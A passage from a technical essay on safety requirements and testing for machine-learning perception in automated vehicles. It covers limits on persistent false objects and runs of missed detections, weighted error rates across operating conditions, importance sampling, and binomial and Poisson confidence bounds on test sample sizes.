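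At ten frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so the limit is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ persistent false objects per frame, or one in 18 million frames, counting each object once.

Computer-vision benchmarks usually report precision, the share of a detector's reported objects that are real. At ten frames per second, a detector that reports five objects per frame with 99% precision produces 1,800 false detections an hour. Its precision is the same whether most of these vanish after one or two frames and never trigger braking, or a few last for minutes. Precision also rises in heavy traffic, because the detector finds more real cars, even if the number of false detections stays the same.

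A very high precision score would not solve the problem either. If the detector's only mistake in 500 hours were one false object lasting ten frames, ten of its 90 million boxes would be wrong. Its precision would be about 99.99999%, which a benchmark of a few thousand images could not distinguish from 100%. The developer therefore has to state the target as a number of persistent false objects per hour.

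### Runs of errors

The time a false object must last before it becomes dangerous depends on the traffic. Oboril and colleagues studied this with HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They found that a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused continuous emergency braking. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm could lead to severe or fatal injuries only if the following car was less than 20 metres behind. They therefore left false alarms out of their main calculation. That choice suits a study of severe motorway collisions, but a developer whose acceptance criterion covers lighter injuries or denser traffic would need to count shorter alarms.

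Duration matters for missed detections as well. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests in which an automated vehicle intermittently lost perception while following another vehicle. The share of collision-free runs rose with the share of time in which the automated vehicle detected the one ahead, but only up to about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, the vehicle could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short enough.

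A per-frame detection rate does not reveal how long the gaps are. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 95% of frames, and the car cannot stop in time if it misses the pedestrian ten times in a row. If a miss in one frame has no bearing on the next, the probability of missing any given ten frames is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹³

At the other extreme, the detector sees a pedestrian in either all ten frames or none, and the probability that it misses the pedestrian for the full second is 5%. This detector is about 500 billion times more likely to do so than the other, although both have the same score.

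Real detectors lie somewhere in between, probably much nearer the dangerous end than the independent calculation suggests, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat against the same wall. If a detector never detects one pedestrian in a hundred because they look so unusual, and misses the others independently in about 4% of frames, its overall detection rate is still 95%. The probability of ten misses in a row is then about 1%, nearly all of it due to the pedestrians it never detects. Improving its performance on everyone else would raise the detection rate but leave this risk almost unchanged.

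A requirement on missed detections therefore has to limit runs of misses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, includes such a limit. The detector runs at ten frames a second, and its requirements apply to objects that the radar places less than four seconds from a collision. It may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

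The sequence requirement is the stricter of the two. If misses were independent between frames, a detector with a 7% miss rate would fail the requirement in about 4% of sequences, and the miss rate would have to fall to roughly 3.3% for 99% of sequences to pass. If the five frames always succeeded or failed together, the miss rate could be no higher than 1%. The requirement sets no limit on misses in the remaining 1% of sequences, so it could still be met if a pedestrian went undetected for several seconds in one of them.

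Counting frames instead of events can also change an estimate of the vehicle's safety. Oboril and colleagues tested a lidar detector, which locates objects by laser, on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three dangerous misses that lasted 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate miss, which gave a rate of 12.1 per hour (the paper prints "per second" by mistake) and an estimate of one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting the three events with the same method would have given one severe collision every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model ignores duration and plan to add it. The detector was an academic one, so neither figure describes a commercial vehicle.

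### The guarantees in a contract

The guarantees in a safety contract can include a limit on false objects and a limit on runs of misses. Burton groups guarantees into four categories and includes limits on the distribution of errors in the accuracy category. The table lists these limits separately because a detector that performs well on average may still concentrate its errors in one place.

| Kind of guarantee | What it covers | Example |
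|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Which objects the component must handle, and at what sizes and distances | Pedestrians within 80 metres, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* |
| Accuracy | How often the output may be wrong, and by how much | Position within 50 cm of the true one, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* |
| Error distribution | How errors fall over time and across kinds of input | Accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas, in Abbaspour and colleagues |
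| Robustness | How far small disturbances may change the result | Less than 1% loss of accuracy when satellite positioning is off by 5 metres, in Abbaspour and colleagues |
| Calibrated confidence | Whether confidence scores match the share of correct outputs | 80% correct among detections scored at 0.8, in Burton |

Different hazards may require different guarantees, or different values for the same guarantee. For example, preventing false braking requires a tight limit on false detections, while preventing collisions with pedestrians requires a tight limit on missed pedestrians.

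The values also have to agree with each other. Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for a component that checks whether a car is inside its ODD, so that hands-off driving switches on only where it is allowed. One requirement sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification per ten hours. The component must also compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, the minimum rate gives 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% requirement would permit 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit permits one. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, but a supplier who received it would have to ask which limit applied, or whether a long run of wrong classifications counted as one error.

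### A contract for pedestrian detection

For example, the contract for a network that draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images can assume that the quality of the camera signal is known, and that another component checks the boxes for plausibility over time and compares them with radar and lidar. Under these assumptions, the network guarantees a remaining accuracy rate of 95%, with the residual errors distributed equally across all scenarios. The aim is to make it sufficiently unlikely that both the network and the later checks miss the same pedestrian.

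The remaining accuracy rate is the share of inputs for which the network gives a correct detection with a confidence score above a set threshold, such as 70%. It is useful when a later component discards low-confidence detections, because it measures how many correct ones remain.

A remaining accuracy rate of 95% does not specify how the network fails on the other 5% of inputs. One network with this rate might give low scores to all its mistakes, which would allow a monitor to catch them. Another might make every mistake with high confidence, which would leave the monitor much less information for detecting them. If the network misses a pedestrian completely, there is no box or score, so only another sensor or an earlier frame can reveal the error.

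The developer also has to define what counts as one input. If it is an image, a picture with five pedestrians might count as correct when the network finds four of them. If it is a pedestrian in one frame, the rate does not show whether misses occur in consecutive frames. The condition that errors be distributed equally across scenarios prevents the network from doing well by day and badly at night if day and night are separate scenarios, but it does not protect wheelchair users if no scenario distinguishes them.

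The 95% figure is an example value and is not derived from a vehicle-level criterion. If the later checks caught 99% of the network's errors, one input in 2,000 would still produce an uncorrected error. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the car meets pedestrians in its path and how long the errors last.

### Published ways to divide the target

Patel and Jung (2026) note in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" for the parts of a system but does not define it. Published methods differ in how far down the system they calculate targets.

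Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, focus on the vehicle and express the validation target in hours or miles of testing. They observe that current acceptance criteria rely heavily on databases of fatal accidents and studies of ordinary driving. Besides this vehicle-level target, the team training a detector still needs a limit on the detector's errors.

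Hofmeister and Kinalzyk (2023), in *Acceptance Criteria, Validation Targets and Performance Targets*, go further and trace the acceptance criterion to performance targets for parts of the system. Abbaspour and colleagues cite them for dividing the overall criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario, which a developer then tests in simulation, on a track or on the road. Reisgys, Joos and Fricke (2025), according to Patel and Jung, also derive targets from a numerical risk criterion, but do so for both verification and validation. Verification checks a part against its own requirements, so this distinction helps a supplier who delivers only the detector.

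Oboril and colleagues estimated from the motorway recordings that a car spends 19.9% of its time in situations where a missed vehicle ahead could cause a collision. To keep severe collisions below one per million hours, the detector may then make at most 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour. The calculation assumes that misses are no more likely in dangerous situations than at other times. This assumption fails if, for example, spray from a braking lorry hides the lorry from the sensor. If half of all misses occurred in dangerous situations, the limit would fall to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

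For each hazard, Salay and colleagues define a pattern of errors over time that would cause it, rather than setting a single error rate. A car waiting to turn left, for example, may pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle if its detector misses that vehicle for several frames or misjudges its speed. The developer sets limits on how often the left-turn situation arises and how often the pattern occurs in it, and must show that the patterns cover every dangerous sequence of errors. The developer then divides the limit on the pattern among conditions that affect perception and converts it into limits on errors in single frames. This method properly accounts for how long errors last, but the developer has to find the dangerous sequences for every hazard through analysis and experiment.

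The most detailed numbers come from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*. They start from 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, a value based on American accident rates, and simulate what happens when a car fails to detect the vehicle ahead for one second. Misses at close range cause more collisions, so the limits are stricter there. At 25 to 50 metres, the detector is allowed to miss a vehicle 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and at 175 to 200 metres the limit is about 270 times as high. They set no limit on false detections because they expect the car's response to those to carry little collision risk. A developer concerned about false braking would have to add one.

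Yu and colleagues then divided the limit between the camera and the lidar. They fed detections from both sensors into a tracking program, varied the errors in those detections and measured the effect on the tracker. They calculated the influence of each kind of error using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They then used these values to calculate limits for the two sensors, and tested the tracker with 1,000 sets of inputs that met those limits.

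That last test does not support their conclusion. They report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame and state that it meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The reported number is higher than the limit even before conversion to an hourly rate. At ten frames a second, it amounts to about five missed frames per hour, roughly 850,000 times the limit. Their printed counts give a lower rate, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame, but that is still far too high. The test recordings contain 5,793 frames, less than ten minutes of driving, while the limit allows one miss in about 170,000 hours.

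### Requirements that miss what safety needs

A detector can meet all its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people expect of a safe vehicle and what its written requirements specify. People expect a car not to hit anyone on the road, but any definition in the requirements can leave someone out. If the requirements describe a pedestrian as a person walking upright, the detector can satisfy them without ever recognising a child crawling after a ball.

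A numerical limit can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues allow the tracker to misplace the vehicle ahead by up to 17 metres when the car is travelling at 130 km/h and the vehicle ahead at 80 km/h. They derived this limit by accepting impacts at speed differences of up to 50 km/h. Oboril and colleagues assume that collisions at speed differences above 30 km/h cause severe or fatal injuries. A tracker could therefore meet the 17-metre limit and contribute to a crash that Oboril and colleagues would count as a severe failure.

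A limit on one error can also encourage a different one. Patel and Jung examined a lidar detector that rejects uncertain detections to keep the share of false ones low. In some of their tests, it met the limit by rejecting most of the correct detections too. A frame in which the detector accepts nothing counts as free of false detections. They conclude that the developer needs a second target, a minimum share of real cars whose detections reach the planner. In the hypothetical emergency brake, a stricter radar check would allow a looser limit on the camera's false objects, but it might also reject real pedestrians who reflect radar poorly.

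Burton considers it essential to safety assurance to argue that the requirements have no significant gaps, but does not develop such an argument. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the developer estimates the remaining risk from tests, compares it with the acceptance criterion and, if the risk is too high, tightens the component's requirements, for instance by raising a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This can correct a limit that is too loose, but it will not reveal that the definition of a pedestrian excludes wheelchair users unless the tests include wheelchair users and each miss counts as a failure.

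## Choosing the sample set

A developer that has set a limit for its detector still has to choose which images to test the detector on. The same detector can pass on one set of images and fail on another, even if every image lies within the ODD.

### Weighted and unweighted failure rates

Burton gives two formulas. One defines the probability that the component acceptance criterion limits:

[Σ p(i) over all i with A(i) and G(i, M(i))] / [Σ p(i) over all i with A(i)] ≥ AC

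Here p(i) is the probability of input i under the operating distribution. The numerator adds the probabilities of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions and on which the component meets its guarantees, and the denominator adds the probabilities of all inputs that satisfy the assumptions. Failing on a common kind of image therefore lowers the ratio much more than failing on a rare one.

The other formula uses what a team can count:

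λ = (samples that satisfy A but violate G) / (samples that satisfy A), with 1 − λ > AC

Every sample counts equally in λ, the measured failure rate. Burton uses λ in place of the operating failure rate by assuming that all inputs are equally likely, which is never true of real driving. This assumption is stricter than necessary. An unweighted count also works if each kind of input appears in the sample as often as it does on the road, because more common kinds then contribute more samples. Burton also asks for this, writing that the inputs should reflect the expected distribution in the ODD.

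He also mentions counting unique samples. If a team deleted near-identical images for that reason, it would underrepresent the most common scenes and lose the frequencies that make an unweighted count valid.

Suppose, with invented figures, that rain makes up 5% of a car's operation. The detector makes an error on 4% of images in rain and on 0.2% in clear weather. Its operating error rate is

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.39%

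A test set with equal numbers of rainy and clear images gives a rate of 2.1%, more than five times the true rate. A set with no rainy images gives 0.2%, about half the true rate.

Overstating the error rate can do harm, because it can lead a developer to pick the worse detector. For example, a rival detector that errs on 3% of rainy images and 0.5% of clear ones would have an error rate of 1.75% on the half-and-half set, beating the original. In operation, its error rate would be about 0.63%, compared with 0.39% for the original.

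The remedy is to measure the error rate separately in each condition, multiply it by that condition's share of operation and add the results. The half-and-half set then gives 0.39% too.

### When the assumed shares are wrong

The weighted result depends on the estimate that rain makes up 5% of operation. The operating error rate here is 0.2% plus 3.8% times the share of rain, so it rises to 0.58% if that share is 10%, and to 0.77% in a region where it is 15%, almost double the rate at 5%. With a limit of 0.5%, the detector passes as long as rain makes up less than about 7.9% of operation. Calculating this break-even share is often more useful than defending a single estimate, because the developer may be able to show that the share of rain is lower in every region where it sells the car.

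The shares must also be measured in the same unit as the error rate. It might rain during 5% of driving hours, but a car might meet only 3% of its pedestrians in the rain because people stay indoors. If the detector's error rate is per pedestrian, the right weight for rain is 3%.

Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of rain from weather bureaus and the frequency of car colours and shapes from sales statistics, but warn that both vary with geography. Recordings from earlier vehicles are another source. Dong and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), point out that nobody needs to label such recordings to learn how often each kind of input occurs. A developer can therefore use far more data to estimate the weights than to estimate the error rates, and can keep updating the weights once cars are on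 the road.

### Splitting the error rate by perception condition

Salay and colleagues apply this weighting to the runs of errors that cause a hazard. They divide each driving situation by perception conditions, such as rain, glare or a crowded scene, which make errors more likely without dictating how the car drives:

P(run | situation) = Σ P(run | situation, condition) · P(condition | situation)

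The conditions must not overlap, and any cases they don't cover go into a "nominal" class. Each condition's frequency is its frequency within the situation, because conditions and situations can be correlated. Rain is more common than usual when the situation involves a slippery road, for example, though lighting has little to do with whether a car is turning left.

To be cautious, each condition's share is the upper end of its plausible range. The nominal class's share is 100% minus the sum of the lower ends of the other ranges, so the shares can add up to slightly more than 100%.

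The worked example is a lidar detector that approaches a stopped car, tested on KITTI, a public set of recordings from around Karlsruhe. A scene counts as crowded if it has more than ten objects within 40 metres. A dangerous run consists of at least 14 frames in which the detector misses the car, in an approach of up to 55 frames.

| | Crowded scenes | All other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operation used | 4.3% | 97.3% |
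| Frames tested | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Miss rate with an allowance for chance | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Resulting limit on dangerous runs | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Contribution to the total | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, and Salay and colleagues identify them as the dominant contribution. Yet the detector's miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes than elsewhere. Their contribution is large because the team had only 67 crowded frames and so had to make a large allowance for chance. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the total would fall from about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A developer should therefore collect more crowded frames before considering retraining the detector.

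The calculation also treats misses in different frames as independent. Salay and colleagues accept this for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which a detector may miss in every frame.

### Splitting the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues carry the division much further. They split the inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. If cell c makes up a share Op(c) of operation, and the classifier gets a share λ(c) of the inputs in that cell wrong, the overall failure probability is

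λ = Σ Op(c) · λ(c)

This is the rain calculation with thousands of conditions.

They demonstrated it on points in a square divided into a grid of 250 by 250 cells, with each point belonging to one of two classes. They estimated each cell's share of operation from the density of the recorded points, then tested the classifier on random points inside the cell. They counted a cell as a complete failure if it contained recorded points of both classes. If a cell had no recorded points, they took the classifier's majority answer as the correct label.

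The unweighted average over the cells was 0.30%, and the weighted average was 0.49%. Weighting raised the result because the errors were concentrated along the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

The 0.49% estimate is doubtful because the same classifier got 1.8% of separate test points wrong. If the test points follow the operating distribution, as the method assumes of its data, both figures estimate the same quantity. The gap was wider on a sparser dataset, at 8.0% against 0.83%. A likely cause is the majority vote, since a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote relies on a strong assumption and that regions of very poor performance may need human labels.

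The method is harder to apply to images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The researchers therefore used another neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimated the densities in the compressed space. They then tested a random selection of cells around recorded images and weighted each result by the cell's density.

This seems to count frequency twice. If the recordings already follow the operating distribution, picking evenly among them selects common kinds of image more often, and the weights then count those kinds more heavily as well. Applying the weights to a representative sample in the rain example would change 0.39% to 0.21%. Density weights are correct when a team picks cells evenly from the whole input space, but a team that picks from representative recordings should leave them out.

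### Samples for different purposes

To estimate an operating rate, a team needs samples that follow the operating distribution, or at least differ from it in a known way. To find failures, it chooses samples where failures are likely, for example by collecting edge cases, adding fog to images or altering an image step by step until the detector gets it wrong. To show coverage of the ODD, it needs examples of every relevant condition, however rare.

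Burton requires a sample to both represent the input space and reveal failures, which is hard to do with one set when failures are rare. If a detector fails on one operating input in 100,000, a representative sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure, while a sample with many failures can't be representative. Dong and colleagues therefore treat testing to find failures separately from testing to assess reliability.

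Suppose a search tries 200,000 altered images and keeps the 1,000 it rates as most difficult, and the detector fails on 600 of them. This 60% failure rate depends on how effective the search is and how long it ran. A better search might raise it to 90% with the same detector. If the team retrains the detector until it passes all 1,000 images, its failure rate on the road may hardly change, because such images may be rare there. The set is still useful because it exposes weaknesses the team can investigate.

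*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the test data for a model's final check over-represent difficult but realistic cases and come from people with an adversarial mindset. Its example is a traffic-sign detector that must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. (Mean average precision is a score that falls when a detector misses signs, reports false ones or draws its boxes badly.) A pass on the difficult set is reassuring if the extra cases are harder than ordinary driving, but it gives no estimate of how much better the detector would do on the road. A fail doesn't prove that the detector would exceed a limit on its error rate in operation.

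### Showing coverage of the ODD

Coverage testing starts by dividing the ODD into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the team expects the detector to handle alike. Paterson and colleagues list six features for the sign detector, with four levels each for rain, fog and glare angle, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. A set that includes each of these 21 levels at least once can be very small, but it may not include a damaged sign in fog.

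They ask for samples of every viable combination. Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the team removes the impossible ones, and each kind of road sign needs its own set. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of levels, which here means 183 pairs. This would include a damaged sign in fog but might leave out a damaged sign in fog at night.

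Coverage shows that the team tested a combination of features, but it gives little idea of how well the detector performs on that combination. A detector that fails on 20% of images with the combination will still pass on a single such image 80% of the time. The list of features can also be incomplete, and counting combinations won't reveal a missing feature.

Standards and recent research treat these choices as engineering work that needs its own documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, sets out a dataset life cycle of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) aims to turn that guidance into measurable requirements. It distinguishes requirements on the labelled content, such as a minimum number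 of different traffic lights, from requirements on the surroundings, such as the distance driven in each country, by day and night, in towns and on motorways.

They also describe collection as a planning problem: covering as many required conditions as possible in the fewest kilometres. This saves money and suits a coverage set, but it distorts how often each condition appears. Two tunnels in 100 kilometres of planned driving may reflect the planner's list rather than how often drivers meet tunnels. A team that later wants an operating rate from the same recordings will need a record of how it chose the routes.

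*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes planning a dataset in four stages. The team derives the scenarios it wants to capture, analyses existing datasets, derives an ODD from the selected scenarios, and then works out what is missing and plans new recordings. The paper argues that a dataset's description must include the scenarios, the vehicle's capabilities and the sensor configuration as well as the vehicle's ODD. The sensor configuration matters because the sensors determine which parts of the surroundings the recordings contain.

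### Correcting for a known selection

A team can still get an operating rate from a lopsided sample if it knows how it selected the inputs. The method is importance sampling. Let q(i) be the probability with which the team draws input i, and p(i) its probability in operation. Each failure then counts p(i)/q(i) instead of 1:

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ f(i) · p(i)/q(i)

The sum runs over the n draws, and f(i) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average over repeated samples, input i contributes q(i) · f(i) · p(i)/q(i), which is p(i) · f(i). The selection probabilities cancel, so the estimate averages to the operating failure rate.

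For 10,000 images, half of them rainy, the earlier example looks like this.

| Condition | Images | Failures | Weight per failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5,000 | 200 | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | 20 |
| Clear | 5,000 | 10 | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 19 |
| Total | 10,000 | 210 | | 39 |

Dividing 39 by 10,000 gives 0.39%. One failure in clear weather counts as much as 19 in rain, so the result depends heavily on a few images. If there had happened to be 15 clear-weather failures instead of 10, the estimate would have risen to about 0.49%.

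The half-and-half set estimates the overall rate no more precisely than a representative set of the same size. Both typically miss the true rate by about 0.06 percentage points. The extra rain does cut the typical error in the estimated rate for rain to about a third of the representative set's. A set with roughly 19% rain would be best for estimating the overall rate.

A team can also use the detector's behaviour to choose test images. If it draws images with low confidence scores at ten times the rate of others, each failure among them counts a tenth as much as a failure elsewhere. Dong and colleagues report that Guerriero and co-authors used such clues about likely misclassifications to choose test cases and still got an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Li and co-authors sample separately from groups of inputs to make testing more efficient.

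The correction works only if the team knows q(i), and nobody knows it for images that an engineer picked by hand because they looked difficult. Every input on which the detector might fail must also have some chance of being drawn, because weighting can't make up for a condition with no samples. If that chance is very small, the input can get a large weight. In a sample of 10,000, a single failure with a weight of 100 adds one percentage point to the estimate. The weights also still depend on p(i), so a wrong figure for the share of rain distorts the estimate as much as before.

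### What makes a sample set usable

Even a well-chosen mix of conditions gives a misleading result if the samples are unsound. University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires the test images to be separate from the training images, and Paterson and colleagues want people outside the development work to collect and manage the final test data. Separate files are not enough, because if a team splits the frames of a drive at random, nearly every test frame has an almost identical neighbour in the training set. The team should instead split the data by drive, or better still by place.

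With this kind of leakage, performance drops sharply on recordings from a new street or month, though a harder street can also cause a drop. Searching for near-duplicates between the two sets is a more direct check. The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers send a model's mistakes back for labelling, retrain the model on them and release it again. Once test images enter that loop, they become training data. A score that keeps improving on the old test set but not on a fresh one is a warning sign.

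The team also has to decide what counts as an independent unit, which depends on what the images share. Salay and colleagues give the example of a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain disturbs the measurements, they treat the error in each frame as independent. If the car's reflective surface is the cause, the error persists for as long as the car is in view, so the unit is the car. For a claim about rain in general, 5,000 images from one wet afternoon show one storm and perhaps one dirty lens, so the unit is closer to the rainy day. The team can check whether it has wrongly treated images as independent by counting the failures in each drive. If 150 of the 200 failures in rain come from two drives out of a hundred, the images are not independent.

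Wrong labels matter more as the detector improves. If labellers make mistakes on 0.3% of images that the detector gets right, the measured error rate rises from 0.39% to about 0.69%, and almost half the apparent errors are labelling mistakes. Labelling mistakes that hide a detector error are harder to notice. When a labeller overlooks a pedestrian in deep shadow and the detector does too, the image counts as a success. The risk grows if another neural network writes the labels, because it may fail on the same images as the detector.

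In Paterson and colleagues' approach, trained staff draw the bounding boxes and then check a random sample of them. The sample must include images on which the label and the detector agree. If a team rechecks only the disagreements, it will find the label errors that made the detector look worse but miss those that made it look better, so its corrections can only lower the measured error rate.

The recordings must also match the sensors on the finished car. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the test images come from a different camera, which they accept because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. Those criteria don't cover where the camera is mounted. According to *Towards Safer Cities*, a change of viewpoint can make a perception algorithm trained on passenger-car recordings transfer less well to another vehicle. Paterson and colleagues' images also come from Germany,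 while the car will drive in Britain. They remove the signs that British roads don't have, but the remaining images still show traffic on the right. Mounting both cameras on one vehicle and comparing the detector's output for the same scenes would reveal a mismatch between the cameras, but detecting problems caused by the differences between German and British roads would require British recordings.

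Synthetic images can cover conditions that are dangerous or expensive to record on the road. Paterson and colleagues add synthetic samples when they find that their dataset has too little heavy rain, but they do not explain how the developer would show that a detector responds to artificial rain as it would to real rain. Dong and colleagues accept simulation only if the developer justifies its realism, covers enough scenarios and checks it with some real-world testing.

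One way to check synthetic images is to compare them with real ones in a condition for which the team has both. For light rain, the team can run the detector on generated images and on recordings from similar roads, then compare which images fail as well as how many. If the detector fails on 2% of the real images and 0.5% of the synthetic ones, the team has little reason to trust its synthetic heavy rain. The generator should also differ from any used to produce training images, or the detector may score well because it has learned the generator's quirks. Even perfect synthetic rain would provide only the error rate in rain, so the team still needs data from real operation on how often it rains.

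## Measuring the failure rate and stating confidence in it

Suppose a detector may fail on no more than one input in 1,000. A team tests it on 1,000 independent, representative inputs, and it fails on one. The observed pass rate of 99.9% exactly matches the target, but a detector that fails twice as often as allowed would do at least this well in about 41% of such tests.

Testing more units lowers this risk but does not remove it. On 10,000 units, the same bad detector would pass only about 1% of the time, but one that fails 10% more often than allowed would pass 46% of the time. The measured rate is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it, so a detector just over the limit passes about half the time, no matter how large the sample is.

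Burton writes that a lower target requires a more precise estimate. The typical relative error of a measured failure rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Reducing this error to 10% therefore requires observing about 100 failures, which means testing about 100,000 units for a detector that fails once in 1,000, and about ten million for one that fails once in 100,000.

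The evidence function should therefore return a confidence bound instead of the raw pass rate. In Burton's pattern, where the evidence counts if E(S, M) ≥ VT, this means

E(S, M) = 1 − U and VT = 1 − p0

U is the upper confidence bound on the failure probability, and p0 is the failure probability that the test has to exclude. Testing 100 units without a failure no longer gives a perfect score. At γ = 95%, U is about 3%, so E is only about 97%, even if the detector is flawless.

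### Tests without a failure

If a detector fails on each unit with probability p, it gets through n independent units without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a detector at p0 or worse, this probability is at most (1 − p0)ⁿ. As in the road test for the whole car, the team limits this chance to 1 − γ:

(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ 1 − γ

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p0) ≤ ln(1 − γ). Since ln(1 − p0) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

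n ≥ ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − p0)

To exclude a failure probability of one in 1,000 at γ = 95%, the team needs 2,995 units without a failure. For small p0, the required number at this γ is close to 3/p0, so each tenfold reduction in p0 takes ten times as many units. Raising γ has a smaller effect, since going from 95% to 99% increases the number from 2,995 to 4,603.

### Tests with failures

A detector can fail occasionally and still meet its target, but the team then needs a larger sample. The exact binomial bound after k failures in n units is the value of U that solves

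Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − γ, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. The left side is the probability that a detector with failure probability U fails k times or fewer. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the clean-run formula. The table gives the number of units needed to bring U down to p0 at γ = 95%.

| Failures in the test | p0 = 1 in 100 | p0 = 1 in 1,000 | p0 = 1 in 10,000 |
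|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | about 29,960 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | about 47,440 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | about 62,960 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | about 105,130 |

When failures are rare, the Poisson model gives almost the same numbers with less calculation. U is then about 3.00/n after no failures, 4.74/n after one, 6.30/n after two and 10.51/n after five. For a failure rate of one in 1,000 and no observed failures, the required sample is 2,996 units instead of 2,995.

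A team that has fixed its sample size in advance can also apply the bound to any number of failures. With 10,000 units and a limit of 0.1%, the detector passes with four failures, which give a bound of 0.092%, but not with five, which give 0.105%, even though the measured rate is then 0.05%, half the limit.

### Test effort for the emergency brake's camera

The camera of the invented emergency brake may produce at most 2 × 10⁻³ persistent false objects per hour. Because this limit is a rate per hour, the Poisson version applies directly. At γ = 95%, the team needs 2.996 / (2 × 10⁻³), or about 1,500 hours, with no persistent false object. If the team allows one, it needs about 2,370 hours.

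This is about a tenth of the 14,980 hours for the whole car because the calculation relies on the radar check to veto 90% of the false objects. At ten frames a second, 1,500 hours still contain 54 million frames. A reviewer only needs to check whether each object that the camera reported for ten frames in a row was real, not label every frame.

As with the whole car, the shorter test is harder to pass. To have a 90% chance of passing, the camera needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit for the 1,500-hour test, but only about nine times lower for the 2,370-hour test.

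### What counting frames does to the bound

All these formulas assume that n counts independent units. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 3,000 frames and it misses nobody. If each frame counts as a unit, the result excludes a miss probability of one in 1,000. But if the frames come from 20 recorded 15-second sequences, each showing a different pedestrian, the team has tested the detector on only 20 pedestrians. The bound for 20 units is 13.9%, so the test can't rule out that the detector misses one pedestrian in eight.

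Measuring in hours doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose 2% of all three-hour routes contain a gantry that always makes the emergency brake's camera produce a persistent false object. The average rate is then 6.7 × 10⁻³ false objects per hour, more than three times the limit. If the team drives one randomly chosen route 500 times, it collects 1,500 hours and has a 98% chance of seeing no false object at all. Driving 500 different routes once each produces the same number of hours and frames, but the chance of a clean result is about one in 24,000.

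Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision of a vehicle's safety monitor as one trial, which is better than counting every camera or lidar reading. They admit that successive decisions may depend on each other, so independence is "only approximate, at best". For example, in six consecutive entries of the synthetic log that illustrates their method, the distance to the tracked object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, which takes about half a second at the logged speeds. The entries include one false alarm and one miss, apparently during a single approach to one object, so they would form one trial if encounters were counted instead of decisions.

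When a team can't avoid dependent trials, it can include the dependence in the model. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model two unknowns, the failure probability and the probability that the software fails again right after a failure. This suits a detector whose misses come in runs. It helps less with the gantry, where the failures recur every morning rather than consecutively.

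### Decisions the team has to make before the test

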